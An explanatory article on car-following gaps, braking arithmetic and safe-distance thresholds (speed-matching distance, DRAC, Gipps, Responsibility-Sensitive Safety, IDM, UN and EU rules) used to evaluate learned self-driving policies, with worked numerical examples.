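# Learned following distances in self-driving policies and the speed-matching stopping distance

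## Following gaps, braking and learned driving policies

Following distance is the space a driver leaves behind the vehicle ahead. It determines how much room the driver has to brake when that vehicle slows, so highway codes prescribe it for people and engineers program it into cars that control their own speed. Simulated cars can also learn to keep a following distance through training, without a programmed rule. Judging a learned distance requires terms from both traffic engineering and machine learning.

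Two cars are travelling in the same lane of a straight, dry road, the lead car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the following car at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The gap is the distance between the lead car's rear bumper and the following car's front bumper, here 30 metres. The time gap is the gap divided by the following car's speed, here 1.5 seconds, which is the time the following car needs to reach the spot where the lead car's rear bumper is now. The closing speed, written Δs, is the following car's speed minus the lead car's, here 5 m/s. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 6 seconds, which is how long the cars have before they touch if neither changes speed.

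The time gap and the time to collision are easy to confuse. If the lead car sped up to 20 m/s at this moment, the time gap would still be 1.5 seconds, but there would be no time to collision, because the following car would no longer be closing in. Human drivers tend to keep a time gap of 1 to 2 seconds, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025). The official British guidance, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, recommends at least two seconds on fast roads.

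### Braking distance and reaction time

A car that brakes steadily loses the same amount of speed every second. Suppose it goes from speed u to speed v in t seconds. Its acceleration is a = (v − u)/t, which is negative under braking, and its average speed is (u + v)/2, so it covers a distance d = t(u + v)/2. Replacing t with (v − u)/a gives d = (v² − u²)/(2a), which textbooks usually rearrange as

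v² = u² + 2ad.

For a complete stop, the final speed is zero and the acceleration is −a_max, where a_max is the car's assumed maximum deceleration. The equation becomes 0 = u² − 2a_max·d, so the full stopping distance is u²/(2a_max). Writing v from now on for the speed at which braking starts, we get v²/(2a_max).

A reasonable figure for a_max on a dry road is 6 m/s². *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism*, a study of commercial driver-assistance systems, used this value as a deliberately cautious maximum, since real cars can brake harder. The full stopping distance is then 225/12, or about 19 metres, at 15 m/s and 400/12, or about 33 metres, at 20 m/s. Increasing the speed by a third therefore increases the stopping distance by nearly 80%, and doubling the speed would quadruple it.

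People do not seem to have much feel for how braking distance grows with the square of speed. In a poll of 10,030 members of the AA, a British motoring organisation, the average guess for braking distance was 25 metres at 20 mph and 72 metres at 70 mph. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) compares these guesses with the Highway Code's figures of 6 metres and 75 metres. The average guess was about four times too high at 20 mph but nearly right at 70 mph.

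All of this leaves out the reaction time before the brakes come on, when the car keeps its original speed and covers a distance equal to speed times reaction time. The Highway Code lists thinking and braking distances of 9 and 14 metres at 30 mph, and 21 and 75 metres at 70 mph. Reaction is a much larger share of the total in town than on the motorway.

Estimates of driver reaction time vary, partly because they use different end points. The Highway Code's distances assume 0.67 seconds, according to the road-safety charity Brake, but the Transport Research Laboratory reviewed the literature for the charity and put the average at 1.5 seconds. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten people in a driving simulator took an average of 0.76 seconds from the lead car's brake lights coming on to first pressing the brake pedal. *Influences of Vehicle Communication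 on Human Driving Reactions* reports that crash investigators use 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for braking, measured until the vehicle begins to respond. At 20 m/s, a car travels almost 17 metres further in 1.5 seconds than in 0.67 seconds, which is more than half the gap in the example.

Automated cars also respond with a delay. Korbmacher and colleagues cite track tests in Sweden in which cars on automatic distance control took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead. Other estimates for such systems are closer to one second.

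### Why a crash depends on both cars

If the lead car in the earlier example holds its speed of 15 m/s, the following car, 30 metres behind, has six seconds to slow by 5 m/s, which requires only gentle braking.

If the lead car now brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s², it stops about 19 metres further on. With the original 30-metre gap, that gives the following car about 49 metres to stop. If its driver reacts in half a second and then brakes equally hard, the car travels 10 metres during the reaction and 33 while braking, and stops with about 5 metres to spare. If the reaction takes a full second and everything else is unchanged, the car needs 53 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary lead car at about 7 m/s, or 27 km/h.

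To avoid a collision, the following car's reaction distance plus its braking distance must not exceed the gap plus the lead car's braking distance. *Effect of Five Driver's Behavior Characteristics on Car-Following Safety* gives this condition for two cars that start at the same speed. Whether it holds depends partly on how hard the lead car brakes. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and brake equally well, their braking distances cancel, and the following car is safe if its time gap is longer than its reaction time. A one-second reaction would use 20 of the 30 metres, while a response delay of 1.7 seconds, the quickest in the Swedish tests, would use 34 and end in a crash. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car at 6 m/s², a driver who reacts in one second stops with less than 2 metres left.

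This is also the weakness of time to collision as a warning sign, because it assumes that both cars will keep their present speeds. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, examined 745,540 moments of car-following on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51% of them the following car was no faster than the lead car, so time to collision had no value. Laughter then calculated what would happen if the lead car braked at 6 m/s² and the following car did the same after a one-second delay. The cars would collide in 7.6% of the moments with no time-to-collision value, and in 13.6% of all the moments that would count as safe under a four-second threshold. The example above is a case of this kind, since it began with a time to collision of six seconds. The crashes in the study are calculated, and the percentages would change under other assumptions.

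### Policies, rewards and training

A driving policy is a function that turns a description of the car's situation into a control command, many times a second. In a learned driving policy, the function is a neural network, a large formula whose numerical weights come from training on experience or examples.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in simulation on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope eventually to run one in a real car. The policy's input, called the observation, includes the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the positions of the nearest 200 pieces of road, and the car's own speed and next waypoints. Every tenth of a second, the policy outputs a steering angle and one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s².

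A reward is a number that the simulator assigns to what just happened. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing otherwise. The longer Tartu scheme rewards reaching waypoints, keeping near the lane centre, pointing along the road and staying in motion, and it penalises collisions, road edges, red lights and harsh acceleration. Neither scheme includes a term for the distance to the car ahead.

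A training episode is one run of simulated traffic from its starting positions to a cut-off, which in Tartu came after 20, 30 or 40 seconds. If a car with a heavy enough collision penalty crashed, the run ended early and the car could collect no further reward.

In reinforcement learning, the network starts out driving more or less at random. After each batch of episodes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to better totals than expected more likely, and those that led to worse totals less likely. Nobody marks individual actions as right or wrong, so a crash penalty can count against a choice made seconds earlier, such as coming up too fast behind another car. Training takes place in simulation because the method needs a great deal of practice. The two networks for Tartu drove for the equivalent of 57 and 630 years, each in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

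Self-play is a way of doing reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy, or sometimes earlier versions of it, drive the other cars. Its appeal, according to *TerraZero* (2026), is that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the exercises get harder without anyone designing them.

The drawback is that copies can learn habits that work only with each other. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the meetings, which a human driver there would not expect to have to do. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy trained only to arrive safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

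Imitation learning uses recorded human driving instead of a reward. The recordings are cut into pairs of observation and action, and training adjusts the network's weights until it gives a high probability to whatever the human did. A policy trained this way should pick up human following gaps, including tailgating. It also needs a lot of recordings, because a small error can carry the car into a situation that no recording covers, where the next error is likely to be larger. Cornelisse and colleagues combined imitation with self-play by adding a penalty for straying from a model of human driving, and found that half an hour of recordings was enough to make a clear difference.

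### A gap in the code and a gap from training

Adaptive cruise control is the familiar example of a gap that engineers write down. The system holds a speed that the driver has chosen until its sensors, typically radar, detect a slower car ahead, and then it adjusts the speed to keep a set gap. The usual target, in the notation of *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* (2021), is

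desired gap = d₀ + t_h·v,

where d₀ is the space to leave at a standstill, t_h is a chosen time and v is the car's own speed. With 2 metres for d₀ and 1.5 seconds for t_h, the target at 20 m/s is 32 metres. The international standard ISO 15622 has t_h between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds. Engineers considered a fixed distance in the 1990s and ruled it out, Korbmacher and colleagues recount, because columns of cars that follow such a rule are not stable.

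A following gap that is explicitly specified can still be too short. The FollowerStopper, a controller designed to smooth out stop-and-go waves at low speed, uses hand-set distance zones that widen with closing speed but do not depend on the car's own speed. In *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, Chou, Gibson and colleagues (2021) simulated it behind recorded lead cars. It stayed about 5 metres back in slow traffic and still kept only a short gap at high speed, where a human driver had left much more. It did not crash, and it passed a safety test based on distance, but it failed one based on time. Because the formula was explicit, the researchers could find the fault in it and propose a modified version that takes the car's speed into account.

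A car also does not always keep the gap specified in its code. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a road test of seven commercial models in which every one amplified disturbances from the car ahead. In a column of eight cars, a 6 mph drop in speed at the front grew to a 19 mph drop at the back.

A learned policy has no such formula to inspect. Its following gap depends on hundreds of thousands of weights or more, no single one of which sets the gap to 1.5 seconds. To find out how far back the car stays at 20 m/s, one has to run the policy in traffic and measure the gap, which may vary with closing speed, traffic density or the habits of other drivers. Changing the gap usually means changing the rewards, the training traffic or the examples, then retraining and measuring again.

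In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars without any rule about following distance, then compared the resulting gaps to a braking-distance threshold.

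## How the speed-matching stopping distance is calculated

Pal and colleagues used the speed-matching stopping distance as their threshold. This is the distance a following car needs to brake to the speed of a lead car that is moving at a constant speed. It is much shorter than the distance the following car would need to stop, because the lead car keeps moving forward.

### Braking as seen from the lead car

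Suppose the following car is travelling at 15 m/s and the lead car at 10 m/s. A passenger looking out of the lead car's rear window sees the following car approach at 5 m/s, which is the closing speed Δs. If the following car brakes at 6 m/s², the closing speed falls to zero in 0.83 seconds. Both cars are then travelling at 10 m/s, so the following car appears stationary to the passenger.

Pal and colleagues apply the equation for steady braking, v² = u² + 2ad, to the motion as the passenger sees it. The initial speed is Δs, the final speed is zero and the acceleration is −a_max, so

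0 = Δs² − 2a_max·d, and therefore d = Δs²/(2a_max).

In the example, this comes to 25/12, or 2.1 metres. Measuring both cars' motion relative to the road gives the same answer. During the 0.83 seconds of braking, the following car averages 12.5 m/s and covers 10.4 metres, while the lead car covers 8.3 metres, a difference of 2.1 metres.

The full stopping distance from 15 m/s is 18.75 metres, nine times the speed-matching distance of 2.1 metres. One of the paper's captions describes the speed-matching distance as what cars need "to be able to safely stop", but a car braking over that distance stops only relative to the lead car and would hit a stationary obstacle.

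The derivation works only if the lead car holds its speed, because the acceleration the passenger sees is the difference between the two cars' accelerations. With a steady lead car, that difference is a_max. If the lead car were braking at 3 m/s², the closing speed would fall by only 3 m/s every second, and the following car would need 4.2 metres. If the lead car were also braking at 6 m/s², the closing speed would not fall until the lead car had stopped, and the formula would have a zero in the denominator.

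At the threshold, the time to collision is Δs/(2a_max). In the example, that is 0.42 seconds, half the time the braking takes. The car still avoids a collision because its closing speed falls as it brakes, averaging only 2.5 m/s.

### Reaction time and braking strength

The formula has the brakes working at full strength from the first instant. If they come on after a delay R, the closing speed stays the same during the delay and the gap shrinks by Δs·R. The required distance becomes

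Δs·R + Δs²/(2a_max).

In the example, a one-second reaction adds 5 metres and raises the required distance from 2.1 to about 7.1 metres. The reaction and braking distances are equal when Δs = 2a_max·R, which is 12 m/s (43 km/h) for a one-second reaction and an a_max of 6 m/s². At lower closing speeds, the reaction distance is the larger of the two. Most ordinary following happens at these lower closing speeds, so leaving out the reaction time removes most of the required distance.

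Because a_max is in the denominator, choosing a value half as large doubles the threshold. The table gives the required gap for a few closing speeds.

| Closing speed | a_max = 6 m/s² | a_max = 3 m/s² | a_max = 6 m/s², one-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 2.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.1 m | 4.2 m | 7.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 16.7 m | 18.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 18.75 m | 37.5 m | 33.75 m |

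If a car travelling at 15 m/s has a closing speed of 15 m/s, the object ahead is stationary, so the speed-matching distance equals the full stopping distance.

*Probabilistic Safety Analysis using Traffic Microscopic Simulation* (2018) calculates a car's available deceleration from the slope of the road and the friction of the tyres, which varies with speed, vehicle type and whether the surface is wet or dry. A 5% downhill slope reduces the available deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². Pal and colleagues do not give a value for a_max when they derive the threshold. This makes their compliance figure of 98.45% harder to interpret, because a higher a_max shortens the threshold and makes it easier to meet.

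### The same test as a braking rate

Traffic engineers have used the same calculation for decades, only the other way round. They take the gap as given and ask how hard the following car must brake. Setting d equal to the gap and solving for the deceleration gives

deceleration rate to avoid a crash = Δs²/(2 × gap).

The usual abbreviation for this rate is DRAC. A car passes the test of Pal and colleagues exactly when its DRAC is no more than a_max, because Δs²/(2 × gap) ≤ a_max rearranges to gap ≥ Δs²/(2a_max). In the example, a gap of 2.1 metres gives a DRAC of 6 m/s², and a gap of 10 metres gives 1.25 m/s².

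*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) traces DRAC to Cooper and Ferguson in 1976 and notes that it assumes the lead vehicle keeps its speed and path. The review also describes the Crash Potential Index, the share of an interaction during which DRAC exceeds the vehicle's maximum deceleration. For a single pair of cars, this is the share of time the following car fails the speed-matching test.

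Researchers usually set the limit well below what brakes can do. *A Novel Surrogate Safety Indicator Based on Constant Initial Acceleration* (Fazekas, Hennecke and colleagues, 2017) lists thresholds of 3.4 m/s² from AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, and 3.35 m/s² from Archer. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) used Archer's figure to count potential conflicts in simulated motorway traffic. At 3.35 m/s², the example requires a gap of 3.7 metres instead of 2.1. A driver who has to brake harder than these thresholds can usually still avoid a crash, but braking cannot prevent one if the required deceleration exceeds the true a_max.

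The same motorway study also counted a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a conflict. DRAC equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision, so this limit matches the 3.35 m/s² braking limit at a closing speed of about 10 m/s. The time limit is stricter than the braking limit below that speed and less strict above it.

Thresholds from different papers are not always comparable, because some authors leave out the factor of 2. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) and Fazekas and colleagues include it. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) and *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) print the formula as Δs² divided by the gap, which gives twice the deceleration the car needs. The electric-vehicle study used thresholds from 2.0 to 5.0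 m/s². If its calculations followed the printed formula, the car needs to brake at 1.0 to 2.5 m/s² at those thresholds.

How one measures the gap can matter even more. The 2025 car-following study subtracts the lead vehicle's length from the distance between the two vehicles' positions. Without that step, the measured gap would be several metres too long, and in the example the error would be larger than the threshold.

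Other safety measures use the same arithmetic. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) includes the brake threat number, which is the required deceleration as a fraction of the available deceleration, and the time to brake. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the time to brake as the time left before braking must start to avoid a collision. With a steady lead car, it is the time to collision minus Δs/(2a_max), where Δs is the closing speed and a_max is the maximum deceleration. A car closing at 5 m/s with a time to collision of 6 seconds can wait 5.6 seconds before braking at 6 m/s². At the speed-matching distance, the time to brake is zero and the brake threat number is one.

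### When the assumptions are false

The derivation assumes a lead car at a steady speed, an instant reaction, a road surface that allows a_max, and a straight path. In the example, a car that keeps exactly the required 2.1 metres has no margin if any of these assumptions is wrong.

If both cars start braking at 6 m/s² at the same moment, the closing speed stays at 5 m/s and they collide after 0.42 seconds. If the lead car holds its speed and the following car takes a second to react, they also collide after 0.42 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h), because the following car reaches the lead car before it starts braking. If the surface limits braking to 3 m/s², a following car that reacts instantly still hits a lead car holding its speed at a closing speed of 3.5 m/s, or about 13 km/h.

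Kuang and colleagues proposed a version of DRAC that allows for the driver's reaction time, R. Fazekas and colleagues give this version as Δs/(2(TTC − R)), where TTC is the time to collision. When the time to collision is no longer than the reaction time, the required deceleration is infinite, because the cars meet before the driver can brake. Fazekas and colleagues used reaction times of 1.3 seconds for unexpected events with a visual cue and 2.02 seconds for those without one. At an a_max of 6 m/s², these would raise the required gap in the example to 8.6 and 12.2 metres.

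The straight path matters because the formula uses the difference between the two cars' speeds as the rate at which the gap shrinks. This doesn't hold when one car crosses the other's path or changes lanes, and Fazekas and colleagues note that Wang and Stamatiadis derived separate versions for such conflicts. Steering in a bend also uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking.

A car that fails the test may still avoid a crash if some of the assumptions do not hold. The lead car may speed up or turn off, or the following car may be able to steer around it. If the lead car holds its speed and path, however, braking alone will not prevent a crash.

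### Why the required gap is zero at equal speeds

When both cars travel at the same speed, Δs is zero and so is the required gap. Two cars doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) half a metre apart meet this requirement, whatever the value of a_max. Adding a reaction time does not help, because Δs·R is also zero. The cars will not touch as long as neither changes speed, but if the lead car slows even slightly, the following car must respond before the half-metre gap closes.

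The formula has a smaller problem when the lead car is pulling away. Because Δs is squared, the formula as written requires the same gap whether the cars are closing at 5 m/s or separating at 5 m/s. The standard definition of DRAC avoids this by setting the value to zero unless the following car is faster. Pal and colleagues describe Δs only as the relative velocity and state no such exception. If they applied the formula to separating cars too, some of the violations they counted were harmless.

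Fazekas and colleagues object that DRAC rates two fast cars with a tiny gap as safe so long as the follower is no faster. Their alternative assumes that the lead car keeps its current acceleration throughout, and that the following car keeps its own until its driver reacts. For example, if two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 metres and the lead car has just begun to brake at 2 m/s², DRAC is zero. With a reaction time of 1.3 seconds, the following car will be closing at 2.6 m/s when its driver reacts, and the alternative measure gives a required deceleration of 2.4 m/s².

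They tested the measure on 20 minutes of video showing 1,290 vehicles passing through an 80-metre section of a tunnel on the German A3 motorway, and found it more sensitive to critical situations than either version of DRAC. They did not check the measures against crash records, so the greater sensitivity could include false alarms. Still, the measure can detect danger between cars travelling at equal speeds, which the speed-matching distance misses.

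*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous driver input, sets a minimum time gap for speeds up to 60 km/h. The gap rises from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h and applies whether or not the car is closing in on the one ahead. At 15 m/s, the gap equals about 23 metres, whereas the speed-matching distance behind an equally fast lead car is zero.

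### Deciding whether braking can still prevent contact

The speed-matching distance is useful for the narrower question of whether a car that is already closing in can still avoid contact by braking. This question comes up when another driver cuts in and the car behind has to respond to a gap it did not set.

The UN regulation uses the formula for this purpose. An automated car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in and holds its speed, provided that the time to collision is greater than

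Δs/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

Multiplying this by Δs gives the speed-matching distance plus the distance the car closes in 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit is a time to collision of 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Below the limit, the rule does not require the automated car to avoid the collision, but the system must still try to reduce the risk.

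The European Union's rule for fully automated vehicles has a similar test, with 0.1 seconds for the brakes to start and 0.3 seconds for them to reach full strength. The limits in its table match Δs/(2a_max) plus the first delay and half of the second, because a car whose braking builds up steadily closes about the same distance as one that starts braking at full strength halfway through the build-up. For most vehicles, a_max is again 6 m/s². For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, it is 2.4 m/s² in cut-ins, because hard braking could throw them over. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the lower deceleration raises the limit from 1.64 to 3.63 seconds.

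The EU requirement applies in all environmental conditions, so a car on a road too slippery to brake at 6 m/s² could not always meet it by braking alone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept the cut-in formula but exempted automated valet parking from it. Cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h, must instead avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path.

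Both sets of rules treat a braking lead car as a separate case. The automated car must avoid a collision even if the lead car brakes as hard as it can, unless the lead car has just cut in.

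## Safe distances that allow for a braking lead car

Two cars are driving at 15 m/s, 3 metres apart. Their closing speed is zero, so the speed-matching distance is also zero and the following car passes the test. Then the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², and the following car does the same half a second later.

By the time the following car starts to brake, the lead car has lost 3 m/s and the gap is down to 2.25 metres. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 3 m/s. The speed-matching distance for that closing speed is 0.75 metres, and the gap shrinks to this length 1.0 second after the lead car began braking. The cars collide a quarter of a second later, still closing at 3 m/s (11 km/h). A warning at 1.0 second would not help, because the following car has already been braking as hard as it can for half a second.

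The following car needed a gap of 7.5 metres to avoid the crash, because at 15 m/s it travels that far in the half-second before its brakes come on. A column of cars driving steadily at 15 m/s, 3 metres apart, would score 100% on the test that Pal and colleagues used. With the same half-second reaction time, those cars would collide the first time the lead car made an emergency stop.

A threshold that rules this out has to allow for the lead car's braking. Several do, and they differ mainly in the braking rate assumed for each car and the response time assumed for the following car.

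### Comparing where the cars stop

The simplest approach is to work out where each car would come to rest. Treiber and Kesting's textbook on traffic flow does this in the chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, using a condition from a model by the traffic researcher Peter Gipps:

gap ≥ d₀ + v·R + v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b).

Here d₀ is the space that should remain when both cars have stopped, v is the following car's speed, R is its driver's reaction time, v_lead is the lead car's speed, and b is the deceleration of both cars.

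When both cars travel at the same speed v, the required gap is d₀ + v·R. If d₀ is 2 metres and the reaction time R is half a second, a car at 15 m/s needs a gap of 9.5 metres behind an equally fast car. It needs 19.9 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s if b is 6 m/s², because the slower car stops in a much shorter distance.

The same condition, solved for v, gives the highest safe speed for a given gap:

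v_safe = −bR + √(b²R² + v_lead² + 2b(gap − d₀)).

Gipps's model never lets a simulated car's planned speed exceed this speed. With the values above, a car 3 metres behind a lead car at 15 m/s should travel at no more than 12.7 m/s, so it would drop back before an emergency arose.

The weak point is relying on a single value of b. According to the chapter, collisions become possible if lead vehicles brake harder than b. If the following car stays 9.5 metres behind and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6, the lead car stops in 14 metres and the following car hits it at 5.7 m/s (20 km/h).

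### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, gave the two cars separate braking rates in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

They doubted that test mileage could show an automated car to be safe. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. At 30 mph, an automated car would have to cover 30 million miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. They therefore wanted rules that engineers could prove a car follows, and the first of these is not to hit anyone from behind.

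For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v·R + ½·a_acc·R² + (v + a_acc·R)²/(2b_follow) − v_lead²/(2b_lead),

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols v, v_lead and R mean the same as before. The new ones are a_acc, the most the following car might accelerate during its reaction time, b_follow, the least it will brake afterwards, and b_lead, the most the lead car might brake. The formula therefore covers a following car that is speeding up at the worst possible moment and then brakes less well than the car ahead.

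Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to regulators. For illustration, take a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², following-car braking of 6 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s². At 15 m/s behind an equally fast car, the required gap is

7.5 + 0.25 + 256/12 − 225/16 = 15.0 metres.

The safe distance behind a car travelling at 10 m/s is 22.8 metres. The 15.0-metre distance is twice the 7.5 metres needed in the opening example. Of the extra 7.5 metres, 4.7 come from the lead car's harder braking and 2.8 from the following car's acceleration before it reacts.

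The proof that this gap is enough relies on the lead car braking harder than the following car. If the two ever reach the same speed, the lead car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so only those two moments need checking. In the worst case the cars stop bumper to bumper, so no shorter gap could guarantee that they don't collide.

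Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a gap below d_min dangerous, but it does not by itself put the following car at fault under RSS, since another driver may have caused it. In the proper response they specify, the following car may accelerate by up to a_acc during its reaction time, and must then brake by at least b_follow until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too short. They show by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that the lead car does not reverse or brake harder than b_lead.

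This makes RSS harder to score from a recording than a plain distance. A snapshot shows whether the gap is below d_min, but checking whether the car responded properly requires the seconds that follow. However, the definition does not depend on how a car makes its decisions, so engineers can apply it to a learned policy, including as a filter that overrides unsafe commands.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later restated RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and used it to prove the rule safe and optimal along the direction of travel. The paper also translated the model into Python and used the model to derive monitors, which compare simulated cars with it and report any counterexamples.

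### What a formal proof covers

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, started from the traffic rule that a driver must be able to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop. They used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to work out exactly which gaps satisfy this rule when both cars brake at constant rates. They assumed a reaction time of zero, reasoning that an automated vehicle can respond almost instantly.

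Their result has three expressions, where b_follow and b_lead are now simply the two cars' maximum decelerations:

- v²/(2b_follow), the full stopping distance. A gap longer than this is always safe, because the following car stops before it reaches the place where the lead car was when it began braking.
- v²/(2b_follow) − v_lead²/(2b_lead), the difference between the two braking distances. This is the usual requirement for shorter gaps.
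- Δs²/(2(b_follow − b_lead)), where Δs is the closing speed. This replaces the difference in braking distances when the following car is faster, brakes harder and would come to rest sooner.

The last expression is needed because cars can collide while braking even if the following car's calculated stopping position is behind the lead car's. In the earlier case of a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s², behind a car at 10 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s², the braking distances differ by only 2.1 metres, but the following car needs a gap of 4.2 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 3 metres, it would hit the lead car before reaching its calculated stopping position.

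The expression also reduces to the speed-matching distance, Δs²/(2b_follow), when b_lead is zero. Pal and colleagues used this distance as their threshold.

Rizaldi and colleagues built a checker from these expressions and proved it sound and complete, meaning it accepts a gap exactly when no collision can follow under the assumptions. They suggest that courts could use such a checker to decide who is liable for a crash.

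The proved distance assumes that the following car reacts without delay. If both cars are equally fast and brake equally hard, that distance is zero, so the 3-metre gap in the opening example would count as safe. The proof is valid under this assumption, but the commercial systems in the Swedish track tests took at least 1.7 seconds to respond.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, also contains a gap formula, and it is easy to mistake this for another safe distance. The model is a recipe for simulating a car that follows others smoothly. The textbook chapter gives the acceleration as

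a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (desired gap/gap)²],

where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v₀ is the speed it would choose on an empty road, and δ controls how early it eases off as it nears that speed. The desired gap is

d₀ + v·T + v·Δs/(2√(ab)),

where T is a chosen time gap and b is now a comfortable deceleration. If the last two terms add up to less than zero, because the lead car is pulling away quickly, the desired gap is just d₀.

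The chapter's typical values are 2 metres for d₀, 1 second for T, 1.0 m/s² for a and 1.5 m/s² for b. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, the desired gap is 17 metres if the car ahead is equally fast. If the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, the gap is 47.6 metres, mostly because of the closing-speed term. That term makes the simulated car start slowing early enough to brake gently.

In steady traffic, the actual gap is slightly longer than the desired one, about 17.4 metres in this example if v₀ is 120 km/h. When the lead car brakes, the gap falls below the desired value and the simulated car slows down in response.

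The car's braking depends on the minimum deceleration that would prevent a collision. Ignoring the terms for steady following, a car approaching a stationary obstacle brakes at the square of that minimum divided by b. At 15 m/s and 50 metres away, the car needs 2.25 m/s² and brakes at 3.4 m/s², which reduces the deceleration it needs afterward. At 100 metres, it needs 1.1 m/s² but brakes at only 0.8 m/s², so it has to brake harder later.

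The chapter describes the IDM as accident-free, but that depends on the simulation, where cars respond without delay and the formula sets no limit on braking. For the 3-metre gap in the opening example, the formula gives a deceleration of more than 30 m/s², about five times what the example's brakes can deliver. A real car that aims for the IDM's desired gap is therefore not guaranteed to avoid a crash, although 17 metres would have been ample in that example.

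### The thresholds compared

The table gives the required gap for a car travelling at 15 m/s. Formulas that need a braking rate for the following car use 6 m/s², except the IDM, which uses the chapter's typical values.

| Threshold | Main assumptions | Behind a car at 15 m/s | Behind a car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-matching distance | Lead car holds its speed, no reaction time | 0 m | 2.1 m |
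| Formally proved distance | Lead car brakes at 8 m/s², no reaction time | 4.7 m | 12.5 m |
| Gipps condition | Lead car brakes at 6 m/s², 0.5 s reaction, 2 m left at standstill | 9.5 m | 19.9 m |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Lead car brakes at 8 m/s², 0.5 s reaction with acceleration of 2 m/s² | 15.0 m | 22.8 m |
| IDM desired gap | 1 s time gap, comfortable braking | 17.0 m | 47.6 m |
| Full stopping distance | Lead car stops instantly, no reaction time | 18.8 m | 18.8 m |
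| UN Regulation No. 157 | Time gap of 1.54 s | 23.1 m | 23.1 m |
| Two-second rule | Time gap of 2 s | 30.0 m | 30.0 m |

The speed-matching distance is by far the smallest in both columns. Behind the slower car, RSS requires about eleven times as much distance. A high compliance rate on the speed-matching test therefore does not show that a policy would meet any of the other thresholds.

The two time-gap rules at the bottom ignore the lead car's speed. This matters little at 15 m/s, because a two-second gap is longer than RSS requires with these values, even behind a stationary car. At 30 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, the two-second rule gives 60 metres, but RSS requires 70.

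### What traffic law requires

Most traffic laws describe a safe gap by its purpose and give no figure. Rizaldi and colleagues formalised the emergency-stop rule from the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the Vienna treaty meant to make traffic rules uniform across countries. The treaty does not give a distance, so they had to derive one.

Section 4 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, likewise requires a gap that is normally large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. It also forbids the lead driver to brake hard without a compelling reason.

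Austria has a similar requirement, with penalties tied to specific time gaps. According to the government's guidance page *Safety distance* (oesterreich.gv.at), a driver caught with a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds faces a fine and a recorded offence. Below 0.2 seconds, the driver loses their licence for at least six months. The 3-metre gap in the opening example is exactly 0.2 seconds at 15 m/s, so a driver who passed the speed-matching test there would be right at the threshold for losing their licence.

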